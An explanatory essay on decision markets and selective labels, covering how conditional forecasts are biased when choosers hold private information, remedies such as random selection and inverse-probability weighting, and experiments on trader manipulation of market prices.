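Language models can give forecasts with the same bias. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the forecasting company FutureSearch asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage. Its forecast was about 62% if the United States legislated a pause in frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it did not. The model had put the chance of a pause at 1.5%, and its explanation was that only a great shock could bring one about so quickly. The 62% reflects the circumstances in which Congress would act, but a policymaker could easily misread it as a warning that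 a pause would make such damage about eight times as likely.

### The impossibility claim

Dynomight later claimed that no change to the payouts can repair the problem in a market on a single option. A trader pays x for a contract, the market closes at price y, and the result is z, which here is 1 if the method works and 0 if it fails. The trader receives f(x, y, z), where f can be any formula, except that if y is below a cutoff c, the lab drops the method and the trader gets x back.

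Now take two traders who agree on the chance that the price will close below c, which is above zero. They also agree on the chance of every combination of price and result if it closes at c or higher. They disagree only about how often the method would work in the cases where the price closes below c. Their overall estimates of the method therefore differ. But each expects a payout of

x × P(Y < c) + P(Y ≥ c) × E[f(x, Y, Z) | Y ≥ c],

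where Y and Z are the closing price and the result before anyone knows them. Nothing in this expression depends on their disagreement, so the two traders will pay the same for the contract. It follows that no formula f can make every trader bid their overall estimate.

For instance, two traders might both expect the price of A to close above 0.5 half the time, and both think A works with probability 0.8 in that case. One thinks A would work with probability 0.2 if the price closes lower, and the other thinks 0.4. Their overall estimates that A works are 0.5 and 0.6, but no payout formula of this kind can distinguish between the two traders.

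The proof is valid, and it uses the same idea as the theorem that every option needs some chance of being tried. But its result can be avoided by relaxing its assumptions. It assumes the lab always drops the method when the price closes below the cutoff. If the lab tried the method in even one in ten of those cases, the traders' disagreement could affect their pay. The proof also assumes traders are unsure whether the price will close above the cutoff. Someone trading in the last minute who knows the method will go ahead is betting in an ordinary market.

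The conclusion also doesn't show that futarchy leads to bad choices. A lab can choose well with inaccurate prices if the best method still has the highest price. In the example, the traders disagree about whether A has a 0.2 or a 0.4 chance of success in a situation where the lab will pursue B. If B has a 0.5 chance, pursuing B is the right choice on either view.

### When information arrives after the price

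Dynomight also offered examples in which the ranking itself is wrong, and Hanson takes up two of them. An ordinary coin lands heads 60% of the time. A trick coin always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. After the markets close, someone flips the coin with the higher price, and the market for the other coin voids its bets.

If everyone will learn the truth about the trick coin a day before the close, traders will pay far more than 60 cents for it until then. They keep their winnings if it always lands heads and get their money back if it always lands tails. The error disappears once the truth is out. (A later section describes a test of this case with real traders.)

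In the other version, the market has a 1 in 30 chance each day of closing at once, and an equal chance of revealing the truth about the trick coin. The market may then close while the price is still inflated. If traders expect the trick coin to be ahead at such a close, they break even at the price U for which

0.5 × (0.59 − U) + 0.5 × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0,

or about 74 cents. The market would choose the trick coin over a slightly better one. The loss in this example is tiny, but it could be larger. If the trick coin had only a 0.45 chance of landing heads, its price would still be about 62 cents, and it would still beat the coin with a 0.60 chance.

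Hanson agrees that the prices in both cases are badly biased and that acting on them would be a mistake. He replies that a chooser can avoid the sequence that causes the bias, in which traders set a price, new information appears, and the decision follows. He says the chooser should announce the decision just before making it and let people with inside information trade. A chooser who doesn't know when it will decide can hold a new market before each possible decision time and include "wait" among the options.

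This last suggestion works for a lab that has not yet run its pilot. The options would be to pursue A now, to pursue B now, or to pilot A and then decide. Their prices would be 0.38, 0.50 and 0.59, so the lab would correctly run the pilot. The problem arises once the lab has the pilot's result and keeps it private.

Letting employees trade may not bring that result into the price. Suppose an employee knows that the pilot went badly. Contracts on A sell for 80 cents and the employee knows they are worth 20, so selling them looks profitable. But the lab is about to pursue B, which will void those sales, so the employee gains nothing by correcting the price. After a good pilot, 80 cents is already the right price, so outsiders see the same price in both cases. The simplest fix would be for the lab to publish the pilot. It could also add a market on which method it will pursue. The employee could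 profit there, and outsiders would learn from the falling price that the pilot had failed.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Mantic Monday*, suggested another use of timing, in which a second set of markets forecasts what the conditional prices will be on the eve of the decision. His example is an election with a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the vote. Oil would raise economic growth and help the Republican candidate win. With or without oil, the Democrat's policies would add three percentage points more growth than the Republican's. Ordinary conditional prices differ by only 1.4 points, because the Republican is more likely to win if there is oil. By election eve everyone knows whether there is oil, so the average eve prices differ by the full three points.

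Alexander admits that the method can fail if something that affects the decision is still hidden just before the decision is made, as a private pilot would be. Just before the lab decides, the price of A is 0.8 whatever the pilot found, so a second market would also forecast 0.8.

FutureSearch tries to fix the question instead. It instructs a model to imagine being in the room with the decision maker and to treat each alternative as a separate hypothetical. The company lists four conditions for this to work: a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. A lab that shares its pilot with the forecaster would meet these conditions and could get the right answer of 0.8 or 0.2.

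If the lab keeps the pilot private, a good adviser should say 0.38, even though 0.8 would score better if only labs that pursue A were counted. FutureSearch says, based on the reasoning it has observed, that its forecasts appear to work as well as a great human adviser's. A track record on ordinary questions would not show whether they do, because the instructions specify a different quantity.

### Making the price binding

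*Decision Selection Bias* argues that the bias can arise only when the decision is based on different information from the prices. If so, a chooser can remove it by promising to follow the market. Anders_H proposed the same remedy: the chooser would commit absolutely to following the closing prices, and bets on the rejected option would be refunded. He noted that the chooser would have to commit to a single measure of success.

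Such a promise would correct the prices in the pilot example, but it would lower the lab's chance of success. If the lab will ignore its pilot and no trader knows the result, A trades at 0.38 and B at 0.50. The lab then pursues B and has a 0.5 chance of success, compared with 0.59 if it had used the pilot. The promise removes the bias by making the lab ignore the information that caused it. The promise is also hard to believe, because a lab with a good pilot result would have to pursue B while knowing that A was much better.

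When the price is binding, an employee with bad news can profit by hiding part of it, so having the employee trade before the market closes may not keep the information. If the price of A starts at 0.8 and the employee sells until it reaches 0.2, the lab drops A and the market voids the sales. If the employee stops at 0.51, the lab pursues A, even though it is the worse method. The employee then profits, because each contract sold brings in at least 51 cents and costs 20 cents on average.

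Dynomight describes a weaker form of this problem that affects honest traders too. Suppose a market leads to action only if its price closes above 25%, and the price is now 30%. A trader who thinks the true figure is 20% can sell, but if the trader is right, the price will probably fall below 25% and the bet will be voided. The bet is likely to stand if the trader is wrong. People with a low opinion of an option therefore have a reason to stay out of the market, which pushes its price up. A stake in the lab's success, like the shares that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, would give the employee a reason to sell all the way down to 0.2.

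Some critics argue that a binding market can create a confounder even without private pilots. Suppose a company uses futarchy to decide whether to build a demonstration project that costs $5 million and earns nothing. Traders bet on next year's profit. Before the project's cost, that profit is equally likely to be $100 million (a good year) or $50 million (a bad year). If traders expect the company to approve the project in 80% of good years and 20% of bad ones, the average profit is $85 million with approval and $60 million without it. The higher price leads the company to approve a project that loses $5 million.

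This argument's weak point is that it assumes the 80% and 20% instead of deriving them from how people trade. If the closing prices already reflect everything traders know about next year, approval tells them nothing new, and the prices will show the $5 million loss. The bias remains if traders think approval reveals something that others know and prices do not yet reflect, which is plausible in a market with few traders. This risk of bias is also a reason for a lab to bet on a narrow result, such as whether method A passes a fixed test, since the company's general fortunes affect that result less than they affect profit.

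### Drawing lots and voiding the other bets

A statistician who knows the confounder can often correct for it by grouping cases by its value. A lab could open one market on A after a good pilot and another after a bad pilot. Anders_H points out that the number of markets soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no confounders would require 1,024 markets for each option, and nearly all would end in refunds. A worse problem in the pilot example is that the lab never pursues A after a bad pilot, so nobody can lose money by pricing A wrongly in that case.

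A random draw can supply the missing cases. In a 2006 article that *Decision Selection Bias* quotes, Hanson imagined a chooser who rolls two dice and, if both show one, decides by flipping a coin. Only prices conditional on rolling two ones would count. Dynomight describes a version with a 20-sided die. On any roll from 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the chooser decides freely. On a 20, the bets stand and the chooser decides by flipping a coin.

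This works for a lab with a private pilot. A bet on A stands only when a coin has selected A, so its price is 0.38 whatever the lab knows. The coin decides 5% of the time and the lab can use its pilot the other 95%, so its overall chance of success falls only from 0.59 to 0.58.

The refunds on the other 19 rolls are essential. If the lab chose at random 5% of the time but let all bets on the chosen method stand, the price of A would fall only from 0.80 to 0.77. If it chose at random 20% of the time, the price would be 0.68. The lab would have to choose at random more than 60% of the time before A's price fell below B's.

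*Decision Selection Bias* also proposes a less demanding scheme, in which the chooser randomly rejects 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. A reader asked whether the market would also have to be conditional on the random rejection. In the pilot example, it would. If the change is a switch from B to A, the lab rejects A at random in 1.5% of all cases. These make up only about 2% of the cases in which it stays with B, so they barely affect the price of B. The price of A stays at 0.8 because the lab still pursues A only after a good pilot. Hanson acknowledges that estimates for the accepted changes could remain biased.

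Voiding most bets makes the market easier to manipulate if the lab also uses the prices when the die shows 1 to 19. A bet on A stands only one time in 40. Compared with a market where the bet always stands, a team that wants funding for A can therefore push up A's price at a fortieth of the expected loss, and anyone who bets against the team has a fortieth of the expected gain. The lab can restore both amounts by multiplying the stakes by 40, but then traders need enough money to cover the larger bets.

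Dynomight's other proposal is to scale the stakes only where the choice is rare. The chooser always acts when the price is high, but acts only one time in ten when it is low, with stakes ten times as large. This amounts to dividing each payoff by the probability of the choice, so the lab must use the right probability. Suppose the lab pursues A with probability 0.95 after a good pilot and 0.05 after a bad one. If it divides the stakes by whichever probability it used, the price of A is 0.38. If it applies one multiplier to all bets on A, the price is 0.73. The lab must therefore disclose the probability when the bets settle, which also reveals the pilot result.

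A decision is sometimes effectively random even without a deliberate lottery. Dynomight credits Hanson with the idea of a market on an election whose bets stand only if the vote is almost tied. A lab could similarly let bets stand only when a pilot's results are borderline, but the price would then apply to A only in borderline cases.

A lab can spread the cost of a random draw over many questions. Dynomight imagines a hundred proposals for expensive randomized trials, with a market on the result of each. A funder picks five at random, runs those trials and pays the traders who were right. It voids the bets on the other 95 and uses the prices in those markets to choose ten more trials to fund. Others have suggested voiding all the markets but one.

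Drawing a single project lets traders use the same money in many markets. If a lab opens markets on 100 directions and announces that only one will settle, an exchange can let a trader with $100,000 stake the whole sum in every market. The trader's expected profit is the same as from staking $1,000 in each of 100 markets that all settle, but the actual profit depends much more on luck. The lab gets forecasts for 100 directions and has to carry out only one that it did not choose. But traders still have to study all 100, and a single draw gives little evidence about which traders are good at judging research.

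The lab must also draw without regard to its private results and carry out whichever project it draws. If traders suspect that it will draw again whenever it gets a direction with a bad pilot, they will expect a bet on A to stand only if A's pilot was good, and the price of A will return to 0.8.

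## What a learner gets wrong when it sees only the chosen branches

Honest forecasters can still learn the wrong lessons. Suppose a lab records every proposal it considers, and a learner (a person or a model) forecasts whether each one will work and adjusts its forecasts as results come in. The learner has no reason to lie, because nobody pays it or trades on its forecasts. But it sees results only for the proposals the lab pursued, and those may differ from the rest.

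Researchers call this problem selective labels, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. Their standard example is bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) points out that a court finds out whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. Similarly, a bank finds out whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan. According to *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), the core difficulty is that the data for evaluating a new decision method come from the system the method is meant to improve.

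### When selection is harmless

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, formalize the problem in a way that also fits research proposals. X is a proposal's visible features, such as the type of method, the size of the planned model and the team's past results. U is information that only the chooser had, such as a private pilot. D is 1 if the lab pursues the proposal and 0 if not. Y is 1 if the method would work and 0 if it would fail. The record contains Y only when D = 1.

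The learner wants the success rate if assigned, P(Y = 1 | X), but the record gives the success rate when chosen, P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1). When the visible features capture everything in the choice that bears on success, the two coincide, and statisticians describe the absent results as "missing at random". The learner also needs overlap, the counterpart of full support, which means that every kind of proposal has some chance of selection:

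P(D = 1 | X) > 0.

A "kind" here is any combination of visible features.

For example, a lab might pursue a random half of its proposals for new optimizers and a random tenth of its proposals for new architectures. Optimizers will be overrepresented in its record, but the success rate recorded for each group will, on average, match what the lab would have seen if it had tried every proposal in that group. The selection won't bias a learner that keeps the two groups separate.

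A lab that chooses proposals solely by highest forecast satisfies the first condition if the forecasts are in the record, but it fails the second because proposals with low forecasts have no chance of being chosen.

### A reversed ranking

Suppose a lab receives 500 conventional proposals and 500 unconventional ones. It pursues all the conventional proposals, and 40% of them work. It pursues only the 50 unconventional proposals for which it has strong private evidence, and 70% of those work. Of the 450 it rejects, 10% would have worked.

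| | Proposals | Pursued | Worked | Would have worked if pursued | Success when chosen | Success if assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 500 | 500 | 200 | none left | 40% | 40% |
| Unconventional | 500 | 50 | 35 | 45 | 70% | 16% |

Only 35 + 45 = 80 of the 500 unconventional proposals would succeed, so they are less than half as likely to work as conventional ones. A learner that sees only the visible features and the results will conclude that they are much more likely to work.

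More data of the same sort won't correct the mistake. If the lab considers ten times as many proposals and chooses in the same way, the learner will become more confident in the 70%. A proper scoring rule won't correct it either, because it rewards forecasting the success rate among chosen proposals.

The mistake does harm once the lab replaces its screening with the forecast. If it stops gathering private evidence and gives its next 100 places to unconventional proposals, about 16 will work, compared with about 40 if it gives them to conventional ones.

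### A correction that makes other forecasts worse

Selection can mislead a learner even when the chooser has no private information. Suppose a lab repeatedly chooses between two methods that each work half the time. The learner's forecast for each method is pure noise, either 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, independent of the other forecast. The lab pursues the method with the higher forecast and breaks ties at random.

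The lab pursues a method with a forecast of 0.3 only when both forecasts are 0.3, which happens a quarter of the time. The scored forecasts therefore average

0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.6,

and the unscored ones average 0.4. Half of the pursued methods work, so the learner appears to be overconfident by 0.1.

The obvious remedy, lowering every forecast by 0.1, corrects the scored forecasts on average but makes the unscored ones worse. The scored forecasts then average 0.5, which matches the results, while the unscored ones fall from 0.4 to 0.3, further from their true average of 0.5. The expected Brier penalty falls from 0.29 to 0.28 on the methods the lab pursues, but it rises from 0.29 to 0.32 on those it rejects, which the learner's track record leaves out.

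A forecast that wins the comparison between branches is more likely to be too high, and one that loses is more likely to be too low. This is a version of the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Applying the same correction to winning and losing forecasts moves one group in the wrong direction.

A more careful learner could check the results for each forecast level separately. It would find that methods with forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 both work half the time, and it would replace both forecasts with 0.5. But it needs enough results from methods with low forecasts. When the lab chooses between two methods, a quarter of the results come from methods with a forecast of 0.3. When it chooses among ten, it pursues such a method only if all ten forecasts are 0.3, which happens once in 1,024 choices.

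### A mistake that lasts

Suppose a lab chooses between method A, which works 40% of the time, and method B, which works 60% of the time. The learner correctly rates A at 0.4 but wrongly rates B at 0.2. The lab always picks the method with the higher rating, so it never tries B. After 100 projects, about 40 have worked, and the learner looks perfectly calibrated. Its rating for B is still 0.2, and the lab has had about 20 fewer successes than it would have had with B.

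If the learner overrates a method, the lab will try it and discover the mistake. Ratings that are too high therefore tend to fall over time, while ratings that are low enough to prevent a trial don't change. An experienced lab can be accurate about the methods it uses and still be too pessimistic about the ones it avoids.

The pessimism may come from bad luck. Suppose a lab starts with no opinion, tries A and B twice each, and adopts the one with the better record. B fails both times with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and A works at least once with probability 0.64. About one lab in ten will therefore abandon the better method after seeing it fail twice, and will collect no more results that could change its mind.

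A learner can sometimes correct too low a rating for B by generalizing from related methods. If several methods similar to B do well, a sensible learner will raise its rating for B. How far it should raise the rating depends on how similar the methods are, and the learner has no results for B to check that against.

### Weighting results by the chance of selection

If the lab records why it chose each proposal, the learner can often correct for the selection. Suppose the lab adds its private evidence to the record, so the learner can tell which unconventional proposals had strong evidence and which had weak evidence. The lab pursues all 50 with strong evidence, and 35 work. It also picks one in five of the 450 with weak evidence at random, and 9 of those 90 work. The raw success rate is 44 out of 140, or 31%, which is too high an estimate for all 500 proposals because those with strong evidence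 are overrepresented among the ones pursued.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects the proportions. Let n be the number of proposals and e(X) the probability that the lab pursues a proposal with features X. The estimated success rate if assigned is

(1/n) × the sum over pursued proposals of Y/e(X).

Each result from a proposal with weak evidence counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar proposals that the lab rejected. The estimate is (35 + 5 × 9)/500 = 16%, which is correct. (These are the same weights that scale payoffs in a decision market.)

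The method fails if the lab keeps its evidence private. The learner then knows only that the lab pursued 50 of 500 unconventional proposals, so it multiplies each success by 10. The estimate is 10 × 35/500 = 70%, the same as with no correction. Chen, Li and Mao found something similar in an experiment with 10,459 home loans whose repayment records were complete. They simulated ten loan officers whose decisions depended partly on a hidden factor related to repayment, then deleted the results of the loans those officers rejected. Models trained with inverse-probability weights did about as well as models trained with no correction. (All the applicants had already received loans from a real lender, so even the complete data left out people whom that lender had turned down.)

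Weighting also fails if the lab records its evidence but never pursues proposals with weak evidence. Those proposals then have no results to weight, and the formula gives 35/500 = 7%, as though all 450 rejected proposals would have failed.

When selection is possible but rare, the estimate is noisy. If the lab pursued only one in a hundred of the proposals with weak evidence, each result from those projects would count a hundred times in the estimate. Nearly two times in three, none of these few projects would work, and the estimate would be 7%. A single success would raise it to 27%. The estimates would average 16% over many repetitions, but the lab makes only one, which could be far from that average.

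### Using forecasts and results together

A doubly robust estimate starts from the learner's forecast and uses the available results to correct it. If f is the forecast for a proposal and e is the probability of selection, the estimate for that proposal is

f + (D/e) × (Y − f).

Suppose the learner forecasts 0.3 for every proposal with weak evidence, when the true rate is 0.1, and the lab pursues one in five. A rejected proposal keeps its estimate of 0.3. A pursued proposal gets 0.3 + 5 × 0.7 = 3.8 if it works and 0.3 − 5 × 0.3 = −1.2 if it fails. These numbers make no sense as probabilities for individual proposals, but their average is

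0.8 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 3.8 + 0.18 × (−1.2) = 0.10,

which is the true rate.

The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is correct on average when either the forecasts or the selection probabilities are correct, provided the choice depends only on visible features. It does not protect against private information, which can make both wrong at once.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, used this formula to train a language model that answers questions by searching for and reading documents. They wanted to know how much each of the model's decisions contributed to its final score. A second model predicted the value of every decision. To correct those predictions, their program took a random subset of decisions, restored the state of the search tools, ran the original choice and an alternative to completion, and compared the scores.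 In a small artificial environment with 2,000 decision points and known answers, the correction reduced the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067.

They also derive how noisy the estimate is. For a method with true success rate p, the variance of each proposal's estimate is

p(1 − p)/e + (1/e − 1)(f − p)².

In the example above, this is 0.45 + 0.16 = 0.61. A perfect forecast would remove the 0.16, but the 0.45 would remain because it comes from chance in the outcomes. Better forecasts can therefore reduce the number of trials a lab needs, but they can't replace the trials.

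Meng and colleagues knew the selection probabilities because a computer made the random selections. A lab that chose by committee would have to estimate the probabilities from past decisions, and these estimates may be poor if the committee's members or preferences have changed. A search tool can also easily return to an earlier state, but a lab that has worked on one direction for two years can't go back and use those years for another.

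### Setting limits on the missing results

A learner that distrusts the chooser's records can work out the worst and best cases. In the original example, the lab pursued 50 of 500 unconventional proposals and 35 worked. If all 450 rejected proposals would have failed, the success rate if assigned is 35/500 = 7%. If all of them would have worked, it is 485/500 = 97%. In general, the rate lies between

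P(D = 1, Y = 1) and P(D = 1, Y = 1) + P(D = 0).

These limits, or bounds, hold however the lab made its choice. They are far apart when the lab rejects most proposals, because the gap between them equals the share rejected. Here the gap is 90 percentage points, so the learner can't tell whether unconventional proposals do better or worse than the 40% for conventional ones.

If a fraction b of the rejected proposals would have worked, the overall rate is 0.07 + 0.9b, which is below 0.40 whenever b is below about 0.37. The lab can therefore settle the question without an exact value for b if it has good reason to believe that fewer than a third of its rejects would have worked.

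Without such knowledge, it is very hard to prove that an existing policy of rejection is wrong. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study when a new prediction rule is certain to be more accurate than the present one, whatever the missing results are. They also require the new rule to be at least as fair to two groups of people. They show that the hardest case for any new rule is when the present rule is right about every missing result.

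Suppose the present rule predicts that all unconventional proposals will fail. The worst case for the opposite prediction, that all will succeed, is that all 450 rejected proposals would have failed. The rule is then wrong about 35 proposals, and the opposite prediction is wrong about 465. The opposite prediction is certain to be more accurate for a given kind of proposal only if recorded successes make up more than half of all proposals of that kind, including the rejected ones. A lab that pursues fewer than half of its unconventional proposals can't meet this standard, even if every project it pursues succeeds.

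### Comparing choosers with different standards

A proposal that one committee rejects might have gone ahead under another. Suppose a funder assigns unconventional proposals at random to a strict committee or a lenient one, and each committee receives 500 with the same mix as before. The strict committee pursues only the 50 with strong evidence, and 35 of them work. The lenient committee pursues its own 50 with strong evidence and 250 of the others, and 60 of those 300 work.

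The lenient committee's record gives tighter bounds. At least 60 of 500 proposals would work, and at most 60 + 200 = 260 would, so the rate lies between 12% and 52%. Chen, Li and Mao show how to combine bounds from any number of choosers by taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. Two committees with different tastes can therefore produce tighter bounds together than either does alone, for example if one pursues most of the good proposals and the other many of the bad ones.

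The learner can also calculate a single figure by dividing the difference in successes by the difference in projects pursued:

(60/500 − 35/500) / (300/500 − 50/500) = 0.05/0.50 = 10%.

This is a simple instrumental variable estimate, which uses an outside source of variation in the choice, here the assignment to a committee. It requires that the committees differ in how much they pursue and that the assignment is unrelated to the quality of the proposals. The result is 10%, but the true success rate for all the unconventional proposals is 16%. The formula gives the success rate only for the extra projects that the lenient committee pursued, which all had weak evidence.

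Chen, Li and Mao note that the formula is correct for all proposals if the difference in how often the committees pursue a proposal is also unrelated to its hidden chance of success. Suppose instead that the strict committee pursues 60% of proposals with strong evidence and none of the rest, while the lenient one pursues 100% and 40%. The lenient committee is then 40 percentage points more likely to pursue either type. Its success share is 53/500 and the strict committee's is 21/500, so the estimate is (53/500 − 21/500)/0.40 = 16%, which is correct. But real committees rarely differ so evenly, and Chen, Li and Mao consider the assumption often implausible.

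In Chen, Li and Mao's loan experiment, models trained to do well in the worst case that the bounds allowed were more accurate than models with no correction, and the advantage grew with the influence of the hidden factor. They even beat models that used the exact formula in a simulation where the formula's assumption held. The researchers suggest that the exact formula did worse because it divides one uncertain estimate by another, which makes it unstable.

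The contraction method of Lakkaraju and colleagues uses differences between choosers without estimating any missing results. It starts with everything a lenient chooser accepted. A model then removes the cases it ranks lowest until only as many remain as a strict chooser accepted. In the example, the model would remove 250 of the lenient committee's 300 projects. If more than 35 of the remaining 50 worked, the model chose better than the strict committee.

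This comparison can test a model only when the model is more selective than the lenient chooser, because there are no results for anything that chooser rejected. Chen, Li and Mao report that Lakkaraju et al. and Kleinberg et al. (2018) applied the approach to bail decisions and found that algorithms could outperform some judges in reducing reoffending. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) also used the nearly random assignment of bail judges. Working with data from New York City, they found that correcting for the missing results made predictions more accurate.

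Research offers fewer natural experiments of this sort. A large funder may assign similar proposals to different panels almost at random, but labs mostly choose among ideas from their own staff. The lab that chooses a direction usually carries it out too, so if a lenient lab is better at tuning its experiments, its higher success rate reflects both its choices and its skill. This is less of a problem with judges, who affect the record mainly by deciding whether to release the defendant.

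### Trying some rejected options on purpose

A lab can produce the missing results itself. Suppose it picks 45 of the 450 rejected unconventional proposals at random and pursues them. About 4 or 5 will work, so the estimated success rate among the rejects is about 10%, with a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points. Adding the 35 successes among the pursued proposals gives an overall rate of 16%, give or take 8 points. This estimate is precise enough to show that unconventional proposals do worse than conventional ones, and it doesn't depend on why the lab rejected proposals.

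If the lab had given the 45 trial places to more conventional proposals, about 18 would have worked, so it gives up roughly 13 successes to correct the learner's mistake.

Statisticians call this kind of trade-off a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player facing several machines must decide whether to keep using the best one so far or try others that might pay more. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates selective labels to these problems, because in both cases a chooser sees only the result of the action it took. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulate a version with two urns, each secretly of a red or blue type. The chooser learns the type of the urn it selects but nothing about the other.

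A trial that looks like a bad investment by itself can be worthwhile if the lab will use the result many times. Suppose a success is worth 1 unit and each attempt costs 0.5. Method B works either 80% or 10% of the time, and the lab considers the two equally likely. The chance that a first attempt works is 0.45, so by itself it loses 0.05 on average. If it works, however, B is probably the good version, and the chance of success on the next attempt rises to 0.72. Each further attempt then gains 0.22 on average. If the lab has 20 further chances to use B, and drops it after a failed first attempt, it can expect to gain

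0.45 × 20 × 0.22 − 0.05,

or about 1.95 units.

The value of exploration depends on how many decisions remain. Wei's *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) proves that, when a chooser ignores the features of individual cases, the best policy is a threshold that becomes stricter as results accumulate. A lab using this policy would accept more doubtful proposals early on than later. A lab that makes one large choice every two years has little to gain from this, unless others can also use the result.

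Meng and colleagues explore non-uniformly, checking a decision more often when its forecast is uncertain, when it matters more for training and when the check needs fewer resources. In their formula, a check that needs four times the resources happens half as often, other things being equal. They also set a minimum probability, so that no eligible decision goes permanently unchecked. Compared with uniform checks, this allocation reduced the error in the training signal by 7% but slightly raised the average error over all decisions.

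### Kinds of direction that nobody has tried

All these corrections need results from proposals that someone pursued. If nobody has pursued a kind of proposal, inverse-probability weighting has no results to weight, and the doubly robust formula returns the learner's original forecast because the correction is always zero. The bounds run from 0 to 1. Comparing committees that all rejected such proposals gives zero divided by zero, and contraction never includes these proposals.

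*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the record contains everything the chooser knew. Knowing exactly why a lab rejects a kind of proposal doesn't tell us how often that kind would have worked. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases because their bounds require some recorded successes and some recorded failures for every kind of proposal. A lab could check this condition in its own records.

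A lab can appear to meet the overlap condition by describing its proposals more broadly. For example, it may have some results for "unconventional proposals" but none for "unconventional proposals with a failed pilot". The broad category satisfies overlap but omits the evidence behind the choice, so the learner again estimates 70%. Adding that evidence to the record fixes this problem but can create categories with no results.

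To say anything about an untried kind, the learner must extrapolate. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2021) notes that this typically requires strong assumptions about the mathematical relationship between features and outcomes. Suppose a lab rates how far each method departs from standard practice, and methods at distances 1, 2 and 3 work 60%, 50% and 40% of the time. A straight line predicts a 10% success rate at distance 6. A curve that levels off at 35% or one that turns upward might fit the existing results almost as well, and the lab has no result at distance 6 to show which is right.

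De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using expert agreement instead. If many choosers consistently reject the same kind of case, the learner records those cases as failures. This may be reasonable in child welfare, one of the settings they study, where experienced workers may recognize calls that don't need an investigation. In research it would make lock-in worse. If every lab wrongly rates method B at 0.2 and rejects it, the learner would record those rejections as evidence that B fails.

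Deliberate exploration can help only with directions the lab tries. The lab must also have thought of those directions, and the list of candidates may be long. A lab that sets aside 20 projects a year for random trials would need 20 years to try each of 400 directions once. Even then, a method that works 60% of the time would have a 40% chance of failing its only trial.

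## Experiments and field trials with decision markets

An experimenter who designs the options can know how each would turn out, including the ones nobody picks. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) used this knowledge to measure whether traders steer a decision when they can profit from it.

In their experiments, an automated chooser tried to draw a black ball from one of two urns. Each urn held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black, and a separate market for each urn forecast the chance of drawing a black one. Traders saw the exact contents of both urns, so a wrong closing price was either a mistake or deliberate. They traded with a market maker, a program that always quotes a price and changes it after every trade. Opening prices varied. If the better urn opened near its correct price and the worse urn opened far from it, a trader could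 earn more by correcting the worse urn's price, but only if the chooser then drew from that urn.

The researchers recruited people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and dropped nearly half of the candidates for failing a test on the rules. They made steering easy by showing the expected payout in each market on the screen, and steering paid about five times as much as honest trading on average. In the first experiment, each person traded alone for eight rounds under one of four decision rules.

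| How the chooser drew | Traders | Worse urn had the higher price | Chooser drew from the worse urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| From both urns | 67 | 17.4% | does not apply |
| From one urn at random | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| By a lottery favoring the higher price | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| From the urn with the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Traders did steer, but only a little. In rounds where steering could be profitable, the combined error in the two prices was roughly 34 percentage points when the chooser drew from both urns, and almost 6 points higher when the choice depended on the prices. In rounds where steering could not be profitable, the decision rule made no clear difference. Steering did not cause most of the wrong rankings. Even when the chooser drew from both urns and nobody had a reason to lie, the worse urn ended with the higher price more than one time in six.

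Teschner and colleagues conclude that a lottery does more harm than good, because it did not reduce the errors and often made the chooser pick the worse urn. The remedy in the theorems also divides each payoff by the probability of the choice, but Teschner and colleagues describe no such scaling. Their traders did not know how likely the chooser was to go against the prices. The experiment therefore tested a lottery by itself, which leaves traders with much of their incentive to steer the choice.

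The second experiment put traders in pairs, with two minutes for most rounds, and compared only the random rule with the higher-price rule. Prices were about equally accurate under both. The researchers concluded that a second trader eliminates manipulation, but the evidence is too weak to establish this. They estimated that the higher-price rule changed the error by −0.6 points, with a standard error of 5.0. The 95% confidence interval, about −10 to +9, includes the 6-point effect from the first experiment.

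The second trader was also unusually able to check the first, because both knew what was in the urns and either could recognize a false price at once. Researchers who forecast an untried method don't have that certainty, and a low price could reflect either bad news about the method or an attempt to steer the decision.

Eight rounds may also be too few for people to learn to manipulate prices. Teschner and colleagues report that they were tempted to trade honestly in their own practice rounds, because most investors habitually push a price toward what they believe. But they also describe the American Civics Exchange, which awarded cash prizes for trading on political outcomes, based on prices when the market froze each month. In its first month, traders manipulated prices just before the deadline, and the exchange switched to a random, unannounced closing time.

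### A market that chose which studies to repeat

The closest case to a choice among research directions comes from social science. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) asked researchers to trade on whether 41 published findings would replicate, meaning that a repeat of the experiment would show a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The findings came from Mechanical Turk experiments published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2015 and 2018. The team included Yiling Chen and Thomas Pfeiffer, who had worked on the theory of decision markets.

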